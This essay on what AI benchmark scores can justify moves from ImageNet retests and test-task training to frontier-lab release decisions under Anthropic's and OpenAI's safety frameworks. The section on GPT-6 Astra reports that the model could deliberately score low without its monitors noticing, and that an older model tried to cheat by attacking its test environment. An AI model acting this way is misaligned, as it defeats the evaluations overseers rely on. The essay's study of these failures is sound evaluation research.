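A benchmark score might be all the laboratory manager needs and still be nearly useless to the hospital's buyer. The manager only has to choose the better of two versions, and she can change her mind next month if she is wrong. The buyer has to decide whether a product is good enough to use on patients' notes.

### A compass and a certificate

In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo uses this difference to explain why people who argue about benchmarks so rarely persuade each other. A policy researcher complains that a high score proves almost nothing about whether a system is ready for use, and a machine learning researcher replies that the field would be lost without benchmarks. Koyejo thinks both are right, because the machine learning researcher uses a score as a compass, to see whether a change has improved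 a model, while the policy researcher objects to people treating it as a certificate of readiness.

Koyejo traces the distinction to Michael Scriven, who in 1967 named two kinds of evaluation. In formative evaluation, people test something during development to improve it. In summative evaluation, they test it at the end to judge whether it works. Formative evaluation only has to show whether a change made the model better or worse. A benchmark that scores every version of a model 20 points too high is therefore still good enough for the manager, but not for the buyer, because the error could hide that a product isn't safe to use.

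A mistake also harms different people in each case. If the manager follows a misleading score, her laboratory wastes some training time. If the buyer does, a patient who had no say in the choice of test may get the wrong medicine. Koyejo adds that a company can usually try a system out before committing to it, while a regulator often can't and also has to deal with companies that optimise for whatever standard it sets.

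He worries most about "migration", in which people use a score for a new purpose without new evidence. The manager's team may make good use of her benchmark result for a year, and then someone puts it in a sales brochure, where the buyer reads it as a promise.

### Valid for what?

Koyejo would therefore stop asking whether a benchmark is valid and ask what it is valid for. Validity is an old concern in psychological and educational testing, for which he cites Samuel Messick's work of 1989, and he names Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach among those who brought it into machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, work it out for benchmarks in detail. On the account they adopt, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, so a dataset can't be valid or invalid by itself. They write the idea as a formula:

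*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

The measured scores of a set of models, *M*(*F*), usually imply a conclusion, *I*, only when combined with further assumptions, *A*. Anyone who wants to draw the conclusion should state the assumptions, look for evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

The assumptions pile up as the conclusion gets more ambitious. Applied to a product that summarises patients' notes, Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions look like this:

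| Conclusion | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The product would do as well on more notes of the same kind | The model is independent of the test notes, which are a random sample and numerous enough |
| It would do as well on other tests of summarising | Its performance holds up with different notes and different scoring rules |
| It is good at summarising medical notes | The tasks, notes and scoring rule capture what good summarising involves |
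| The hospital should use it | The rule for deciding reflects real benefits and harms, is fair to different groups of patients and does no wider damage |

A hospital could have excellent evidence for the first three lines and still be wrong to buy the product, for example if it leaves out more from the notes of patients who speak through an interpreter.

Most of these conclusions can be about either a model's level of performance or its rank. Sometimes only the level matters. In a 2017 contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models that predicted how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Sociologists wanted to know whether such outcomes are predictable at all, and knowing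 which team won didn't help them answer that. Even the low scores don't settle the question, because better predictions might be possible with more families or with facts the survey never recorded.

### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticise the third line of the table. They object to benchmarks that people treat as measures of a general ability, such as "language understanding". The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

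Raji and colleagues think researchers fill benchmarks in much the same way. GLUE, an influential set of English-language tests, started from about 30 ideas that its creators gathered in an informal survey of colleagues. They dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing, and they didn't use a theory of language to decide which skills to cover. ImageNet, the photograph benchmark, has a similar problem, as 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Yet in 2021, when its model beat the human score on GLUE's successor, Microsoft called the result a milestone toward general AI.

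The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time. That might satisfy a botanist who sorts irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%. An average over many tests adds together percentages that don't mean the same thing.

Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and use other methods, such as studying a model's errors, for broader questions. Their argument is convincing against reading a score as an amount of general ability, but weaker against using scores to rank models. The questions in a pub quiz are arbitrary too, but the winner probably knows more than the person who comes last. Researchers have tested whether the same is true of AI models, most thoroughly on ImageNet.

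### How quickly a test wears out

Statistical theory gave people reason to expect that ImageNet's rankings would go bad, because researchers had used the same test images for years. Suppose a test has *n* questions and researchers submit *k* models. Each model has a score on the test and a true accuracy, which is what it would score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Leaving out constants, the largest gap we should expect between the two is roughly:

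submissions fixed in advance: √(log *k* ÷ *n*)

submissions that depend on earlier scores, in the worst case: √(*k* ÷ *n*)

With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the first formula gives about 3 percentage points and the second about 32. Reducing the worst case to 3 points would require about 1.1 million questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out more generally that this kind of reuse can greatly increase the number of examples needed.

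The first formula grows slowly because each extra submission adds only one more chance of a lucky score, as in the example of the 100 systems. The second grows faster because people can combine what they learn from many scores. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and someone who knows nothing submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Her best set will score about 51.6%. If she reverses all the answers in every set that scored below half, and then picks the most common answer to each question across all 1,000 sets, the combined answers will score about 60%, although she would still get only 50% on a new test.

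Computer vision researchers were less blatant, but they saw each other's scores, copied the designs that had done well and adjusted their own models using the test images, so the second formula applied.

### The ImageNet retest

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set to check how well models' scores held up on new images. They collected 10,000 images from Flickr, the source of the originals, and from a similar period. They paid online workers to confirm what each image showed, using instructions similar to the originals. Then they ran a wide range of published models on the new images.

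Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test. The model that scored best on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed.

The drop could have had three causes. The new images might have been an unlucky sample, but with 10,000 of them luck should account for only about one point. Researchers might have adapted their models to the old images, or the new images might have been harder. To separate these last two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If adaptation were to blame, the newer models should have lost more, since their makers had more years of scores to learn from. They lost slightly less. A straight line fitted the results well, in percentages:

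new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%, so a ten-point lead would become a lead of about eleven points.

The researchers therefore blamed harder images, and a further experiment supported this explanation. They had asked at least ten workers about each image, so they knew how many agreed that it showed, say, a spaniel. From the same pool, they built three test sets, all correctly labelled. On average, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on images that workers had selected about as often as the originals, fell by 3.2 on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and rose by 2.1 on the images that workers had selected most often. The choice among these three reasonable rules changed the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst networks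 built after AlexNet. A statement that a model recognises objects with 83% accuracy therefore means very little without an explanation of how the images were chosen.

The retest has limits as a defence of rankings. It can't rule out that adaptation had inflated every model's score by the same amount. The original leader also came third on the new images, and the model that had been fourth came first. Only 0.4 points had separated them on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. The stability of the overall order therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

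Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why years of reuse did so little harm. Researchers may pay attention only to scores that clearly beat the record, and so learn little from the rest. Or the models people build may be too similar for anyone to find one that fits the test images by accident. The retest results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Salaudeen and Hardt later made a bigger change by building ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, they designed it to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in every other way. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues had shown that the ranking of finished models held on new test images, and ImageNot extended this to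 a ranking of methods on new training data, which is closer to what a reviewer of a paper on training methods needs to know.

However, the comparison covered six methods that, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, had all already improved scores on ImageNet. It doesn't show how ImageNot would have ranked the methods that researchers gave up because they did badly on ImageNet.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet rankings were good evidence of engineering progress in computer vision, but that absolute scores were poor evidence of how well a model classifies images in general. They also question how well the scoring rule captures the ability it is meant to measure. About 20% of the images have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one. Contestants could therefore offer five guesses for each image, and one right guess earned full marks, even if the others included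 "tiger" and "shovel" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. When other researchers rescored models using every label that experts considered acceptable, the better models' leads shrank.

### Unequal practice

ImageNet's competitors mostly trained on the same supplied images. Language model companies train on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, and outsiders don't know what each one included. One company may have added thousands of school-style multiple-choice questions, while another may have added none.

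In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean training a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the model to have seen any of the test questions, and they don't regard it as malpractice. But it can change a ranking. One family of models may beat another because its developers trained it more on that kind of task.

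Their remedy is to fine-tune every model (train it a little further) on the same set of examples of the task before testing it. A model that has already had a lot of training on the task should gain little from this, while one that has had little may gain a great deal. If one model scores 70% and another 65% before fine-tuning, and they score 72% and 76% after it, the second model was the more capable one from the start.

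Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this adjustment to MMLU, a set of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions. Before the adjustment, newer models seemed to get more accuracy than older ones from the same amount of computation. Afterwards, they found that old and new models followed the same curve of accuracy against computation. So on this test, at least, much of the apparent improvement in model-building came from better preparation for the test. They also found that most cases of emergence, where an ability appears suddenly once models reach a certain size, largely disappeared, because smaller models could do the task too once they had practised it.

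Whether to make this adjustment depends on the decision. The reviewer wants to know if a new training method is better, so she should ask for equal practice. But the hospital's buyer will use the product as it comes. If a vendor has trained its model on thousands of medical summaries, that is a good reason to prefer it, and adjusting the score to remove that advantage would mislead her. Outsiders also can't make the adjustment unless the developer lets them fine-tune the model.

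### When a weak model changes the winner

Language models can attempt almost any task, so researchers often test them on dozens and combine the results. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others rank the models on each task and combine the ranks, which can produce odd results.

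Suppose models A and B compete on five tasks. A wins three of them and B wins two, so A has the better average rank. Then somebody enters model C, which is worse than B at everything but better than A on the last two tasks:

| | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C enters | 1st | 2nd | 1.4 |
| B, before C enters | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| A, after C enters | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
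| B, after C enters | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and nobody would choose C over B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-20th century that with three or more candidates, no voting rule that combines rankings can guarantee all three of these conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ignores irrelevant candidates, and no single voter decides every contest.

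Averaging the scores avoids this problem, because A's average doesn't depend on which other models are entered. But the result then depends on how each task is scored. Suppose A gets 80% and 40% on two tasks, and B gets 70% and 48%. A has the higher average, 60% to 59%. If the second task offers four choices per question, an evaluator might reasonably correct its scores for guessing, so that 25% becomes zero and 100% stays the same. A's score on that task falls to 20% and B's to about 31%. A still leads on the first task and B on the second, but B now has the higher average, 50.3% to 50%.

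The danger is greater when the tasks rank the models differently. If every task put the models in the same order, adding a weak model could not change the order of the leaders. Zhang and Hardt studied 18 benchmarks, seven that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks, and found that the more diverse ones were more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Adding more kinds of task to answer Raji and colleagues may make a benchmark a better measure of general ability, but it also makes the overall ranking less stable.

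Arrow's proof assumes that the tasks could rank the models in any order, but real results may be more regular. For example, it may be possible to arrange the models in a line so that on each task one model does best and the others do worse the further they are from it. Voting rules work much better when rankings have this "single-peaked" structure, which *Beyond Arrow* (2026) illustrates with results from MMLU. More simply, the buyer can ignore the overall ranking and look at the few tasks that resemble her own.

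### What practitioners do with scores

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, asked 19 people in the United States how they used benchmarks in their work. They included academics, policy researchers, programmers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. All of them used scores to compare models, but they differed over whether a better score was enough to act on.

In research, a benchmark score was usually enough. One participant said that if an academic paper "doesn't beat the benchmark, it won't get published". People who worked on products or policy wanted more evidence. A software developer said people made small changes to their code because of benchmarks, but "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" because of one. A research scientist who worked on products said he got very nervous when people called a model ready to launch because of a benchmark. Several participants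 built their own tests, or had people try the model, because the public benchmarks didn't resemble their users' work.

The exceptions fit the theory of validity. A developer of speech recognition systems was satisfied with the standard benchmarks, which count wrongly transcribed words, because users want the right words. A medical AI researcher found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to how models performed in the clinic. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools at an American hospital, none of which performed as well there as its accuracy against experts' answers had suggested.

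We can't estimate how common any of these habits are from nineteen interviews. The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts and those of earlier participants, and all but three were recorded as men. Koyejo co-wrote the paper, so his essay and the interviews aren't independent support for the same distinction. The interviews took place in September 2024, and people may trust scores more or less now.

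Participants were more willing to reject a model for a low score than to accept one for a high score. A research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. This makes sense if nearly every good model passes a test and many bad ones pass it too. Suppose 50 of 100 products are good enough for the hospital, and 48 of those pass a benchmark along with 30 of the others. Only 62% of the products that pass are good enough, so the buyer can't rely on a pass. But only two of the 22 that fail are good enough, so she loses little by dropping them all.

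This advice can go wrong if the test is unfair, as many tasks in the coding benchmarks were. If it failed 15 of the good products and 20 of the bad ones, 43% of the products she dropped would have served the hospital well. Before using a benchmark even to shorten her list, she should have the doctors try one or two of the products that failed.

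## Can a test score decide whether a model is safe to release?

Unlike the hospital's buyer, who hopes that a product will score well, an AI company testing whether its new model could help somebody make a biological weapon hopes for a low score. Several companies have promised to match a model's safeguards to its capabilities, which they assess with tests. In 2026, the best models did so well on many of these tests that the results were no longer reassuring.

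### If the model can, then the company must

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help with a biological weapon, the company must have stricter safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. GovAI, an AI policy research group, adds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical.

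The "if" part of each commitment is a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. No benchmark tests this directly, so the company gives the model shorter research tasks as a proxy and sets cut-off scores for them.

A low score on an easy test can rule out a danger, because a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses probably can't guide someone through making one. A high score on a demanding, realistic test can show that the danger exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February, sets both kinds of cut-off for some long virology tasks. A score below 50% means the model doesn't need the company's third level of safeguards, a score above 80% means it does, and anything in between calls for more evidence. Opus 4.6 scored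 79% on one task and 90% on the other, and Anthropic released it with those safeguards.

### What a pass is worth

When a model passes a test, the odds that it is dangerous change like this:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of dangerous models that pass ÷ share of harmless models that pass)

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. The test is new, and only a few harmless models can pass it. Two years later, models have improved in general and most harmless ones pass too:

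| | New test | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 98% | 99% |
| Harmless models that pass | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 69% | 10.4% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 0.2% | 2.2% |

On the saturated test, a pass raises the estimate only from 10% to 10.4%, so the evaluators learn almost nothing from it. A fail would still reassure them, but hardly any model fails.

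Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how this happens question by question:

usefulness of a question = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how well developers or their models already know the question. The curve φ peaks at zero, so a question separates the best models most clearly when its difficulty is close to their ability. As *c* rises, easy questions stop separating the best models, and somebody has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang argue that this gets steeply more expensive because few experts can do it, though they assume this steep rise in their model rather than derive it.

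To inform a release decision, a test's questions have to require the same skills as the dangerous task, as well as being about as hard. A very hard question about medieval law might distinguish well between the best models, but it would be useless for deciding whether any of them can help make a weapon.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic could have ruled out the research threshold if Opus 4.6 had scored below certain cut-offs, but the model had roughly reached them. On one task, it did more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the standard one, so a standard score could understate its ability. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could do the whole job. The company's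 chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision.

METR, which Anthropic had shown the survey questions, later reviewed this argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most reassuring answer to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, so even sixteen answers of this kind couldn't have shown that the chance was low.

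Five of the sixteen had first chosen a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more sceptical on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question about the actual threshold. Because Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up could only make the result less worrying. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but had seen only summaries of the conversations.

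METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this kind of automation was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied instead on evidence from outside the company, including its own measurements and months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use did not exist on the day of the release. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but warned that the company's process "is breaking down".

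The threshold may also be in the wrong place. METR points out that AI could do all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation but could still speed up AI progress enormously.

Anthropic still took the precaution of writing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, though its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful case, because if the precaution proved unnecessary, the company would have lost little more than the time spent writing the report. The other safeguard the policy required at this threshold was already in place.

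The next safeguards would cost much more. On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. It said its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show it was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and said one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, it cited a RAND report's conclusion that the strictest standard of protection against theft by governments was not currently possible.

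Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals that the company will grade itself on, and requires a Risk Report every three to six months. By July, its change log listed four further revisions.

Later system cards rely on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not surpass the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research and "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. Comparison is reasonable and saves work, but it repeats any mistake the company made in judging the earlier model.

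These cards also cover whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress, meaning a sustained doubling of the pace. A forum post by andsoitis quotes what appears to be Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April. Anthropic had found its models' scores on a capability index rising faster than before, though how much faster depended heavily on the data and the method. It attributed the acceleration to advances that human researchers had made without much help from AI. The index could show that progress was faster but not why, so Anthropic had to judge the cause. If the estimated speed-up were close to twofold, the margin of error would also leave it unclear whether the pace had doubled.

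### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had only a few days of preliminary tests and some expert assessments, but it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that the model might be Critical, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)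 said that it was.

One piece of evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and checks how far the model gets towards a working attack. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

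OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the launch, lists scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two versions of the test may not count success in the same way, so we can't treat the drop from 100% to 39% as the effect of contamination. Astra's lead over the older model is more informative. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

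Neither benchmark tests whether a model meets the definition of Critical, which requires the model to start without a known flaw. OpenAI's security experts came closer to such a test by giving Astra the source code of a browser and an operating-system kernel and asking it to break into each. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It broke into the kernel within 12 hours.

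The security company Irregular ran its own tests. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI measured all these successes and failures, but it had to judge whether two systems, a browser and a kernel, counted as "many". Its decision is still defensible, because a success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that it needed more time or a better harness. If Astra can break into a widely used browser without help, its failures on other systems are only somewhat reassuring.

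Commercial motives could have pushed OpenAI either way. The designation delayed the release and required expensive safeguards, but it also advertised Astra's power.

The designation didn't decide whether OpenAI could release Astra, because the framework lets a company release a Critical model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI again relied partly on test scores to judge whether they did. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also gave both models very hard security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

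Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, for example, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing, at least when researchers pushed it to. This seriously weakens a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

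### Virologists' questions and laboratory work

In biology, OpenAI classified Astra as High, the lower of the two levels, as a precaution. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.3%, below the threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, since a model might know the answer but refuse to give it, and the score rose to 90.0%. This cautious rule is a good one for the purpose, but whether Astra exceeded the threshold depended on someone's choice to use it.

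On another test, of practical problems in virology, human experts average 22.1%, while Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Astra 55.8%. These scores don't show that either model could turn a beginner into a capable virologist, because a beginner also has to keep cells alive, measure tiny volumes and notice when something has gone wrong. OpenAI suspects that such hands-on skill is one of the main obstacles.

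Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the others had only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show that the models were harmless. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. The trial would probably not have detected a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%. But it is evidence that these models could not reliably guide a novice through the work. Opus 4.6 and Astra are newer, so we can't tell from their high scores or from this trial how much they would help.

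Anthropic complains of the same difficulty with a laboratory trial it supported. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. A company could run larger trials continuously, but it would have to decide whether to hold back a model for months while waiting for results. OpenAI treats Astra as High in the meantime and accepts that future trials might change its view.

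### Fixed thresholds or free judgement

People who want fixed thresholds don't trust a company to judge its own product while its rivals are launching theirs. If the company has promised in advance to act on any score above 80%, anyone can tell that a score of 90% requires action. Anthropic admits that time pressure led its staff to use Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was testing Opus 4.6. It saw little danger in this case, but warned that teams under pressure may accept changes they don't fully understand.

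However, companies can move thresholds. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts with doctorates used a model to write instructions for producing a virus that is difficult to make, and graders counted the critical failures in each set, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning sign. Experts who used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures. After further analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8 for the Opus 4.6 round.

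The change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, although they also had a day less to work. But a later model with an average of 3 would have crossed the old threshold and not the new one. Anthropic may well be right to change it, since instructions with three critical failures probably won't produce a virus. But an outsider who can't see the analysis can't tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient.

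Discretion lets a developer consider obvious evidence that a fixed rule can ignore. A rule that declared a model Critical at 90% on ExploitBench would have made no allowance for contamination, while OpenAI could discount the score, write new questions and ask experts to try the real task. But critics can't recalculate a decision that depends on such a mixture of evidence. They could reject the survey of 16 employees as weak evidence, as METR did, but they couldn't show that the employees were wrong.

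Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the new policy to upset people who had valued the earlier version's "hard commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, he points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including when competitors didn't make similar promises. This is fair, but it also strengthens the argument for outside rules, because a company isn't really bound by a promise it can revise.

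### What regulators use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses more than one measure to decide whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. It presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which a regulator can check without running the model. The European Commission can also put a model in this category on other grounds, and must consider criteria such as benchmarks and evaluations, the model's size, its training data and its number of users. The developer may still sell such a model, but must do more to assess and reduce its risks.

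The number of calculations is itself a proxy, and a poor one for a small model trained very efficiently. But it is hard to dispute, which matters more for deciding which companies a regulator should look at than for deciding which models are safe.

Anthropic says that California, New York and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have also started to require leading developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. Critics can then hold a company to its published plans. But if the company sets its own thresholds, requiring it to publish them doesn't ensure that they are good.

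### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A safety case may offer a middle course. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in which the developer links each claim to its evidence. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A score can support one step of the argument, such as "this model cannot find unknown flaws in a modern browser", and a critic can attack that step without disputing the whole argument.

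Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this, and METR's review shows what an outsider can do with one. METR identified five main claims and agreed with four. It was uncertain about the remaining one, which was that a model that can't fully automate research must pose little risk of this kind. It also noted that Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences without arguing for the connection. When Anthropic disclosed that one employee had never directly answered the survey's main question, METR objected to the claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

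But METR began its official review about a month after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so the review could not have influenced the decision to release it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but in future METR wants companies to be able to redact only sensitive details. A review can't offer much protection if it starts after the release and the company can block its publication.

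*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls for sustained funding for evaluators outside the AI companies and favours several imperfect signals over one definitive metric. Using several signals is sound advice as long as they fail in different ways. A benchmark, a staff survey and a review by the same company's experts may all make a model look safer than it is, for example if none of them is based on the model running with its best harness.

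Outside evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, or the next model may be trained on them. Esposito and Zhang therefore say that publishing a benchmark's questions makes it less valid, while publishing its procedures makes it more valid. A company could leave the questions with an evaluator and announce beforehand how it will choose the harness, count refusals and set the threshold. The public still couldn't check each answer, but it could see whether the company had changed the rules after learning the score.

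## How should an evaluation be planned so that it answers a stated question?

A company has to work out which decision depends on the result before it chooses any tasks. Otherwise it can announce its rules in advance, keep to them, and still test something that has little to do with that decision.

There is plenty of advice on planning an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies and sorted them into five groups, from design to publication. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft covers three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries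 and the European Union, builds on that draft for evaluators outside the AI companies. But *Evaluation Cards* left out tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and the International Network's guide doesn't fully cover them either, so a firm that wants to buy a coding agent has to adapt the advice for itself.

Suppose a firm runs a booking system for ferry companies. The programmer who did most of the maintenance is retiring, and the firm must sign a one-year contract for one of two coding agents, A or B. A scores 82% on a public benchmark and B scores 70%, but A costs €10,800 more a year.

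### The decision and who pays for a mistake

The firm should start by writing down the decision, the deadline and the people a wrong choice would harm, because these determine how much evidence is worth collecting. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to first establish how much risk each affected group will accept. They would demand much stronger evidence for a claim about medical triage than for one about puzzle games.

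The firm handles about 900 maintenance tickets a year, each a request to repair or update something. When its programmers reject an agent's patch, one of them has to spend about two more hours on the ticket, at €60 an hour. The yearly saving from choosing A over B is therefore:

saving = 900 × 2 × €60 × (A's acceptance rate − B's acceptance rate)

This equals the €10,800 difference in price when A's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's. If the firm had only 90 tickets a year, A could make up the price difference only if the programmers accepted all of its patches and none of B's, so the firm could choose B without testing anything.

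The director will sign the contract, but the programmers will have to repair bad patches, and passengers could lose their bookings. The programmers agree to work with either agent as long as a person reviews every patch. Nobody can ask the passengers, and no affordable test could run long enough to show that serious accidents are rare. The firm therefore decides to keep both agents away from the code that handles payments.

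### The claim that the score must support

Next, the firm has to state what it wants to conclude. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, meaning something people can measure directly, from claims about an abstract construct, such as "A is the better programmer." The firm needs much less evidence to check a claim about a criterion, such as "Our programmers would accept A's patches on at least 10 percentage points more of our tickets than B's."

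They show the difference with GPQA, the set of multiple-choice science questions. Suppose a developer uses a high score to claim that its model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The developer has to show that GPQA covers those subjects well and that the result holds in other settings. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, it also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict, for example, results in real graduate exams. The paper that introduced GPQA offers no such evidence. To claim that the model can reason, the developer must also show that the model isn't relying on memory and that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning.

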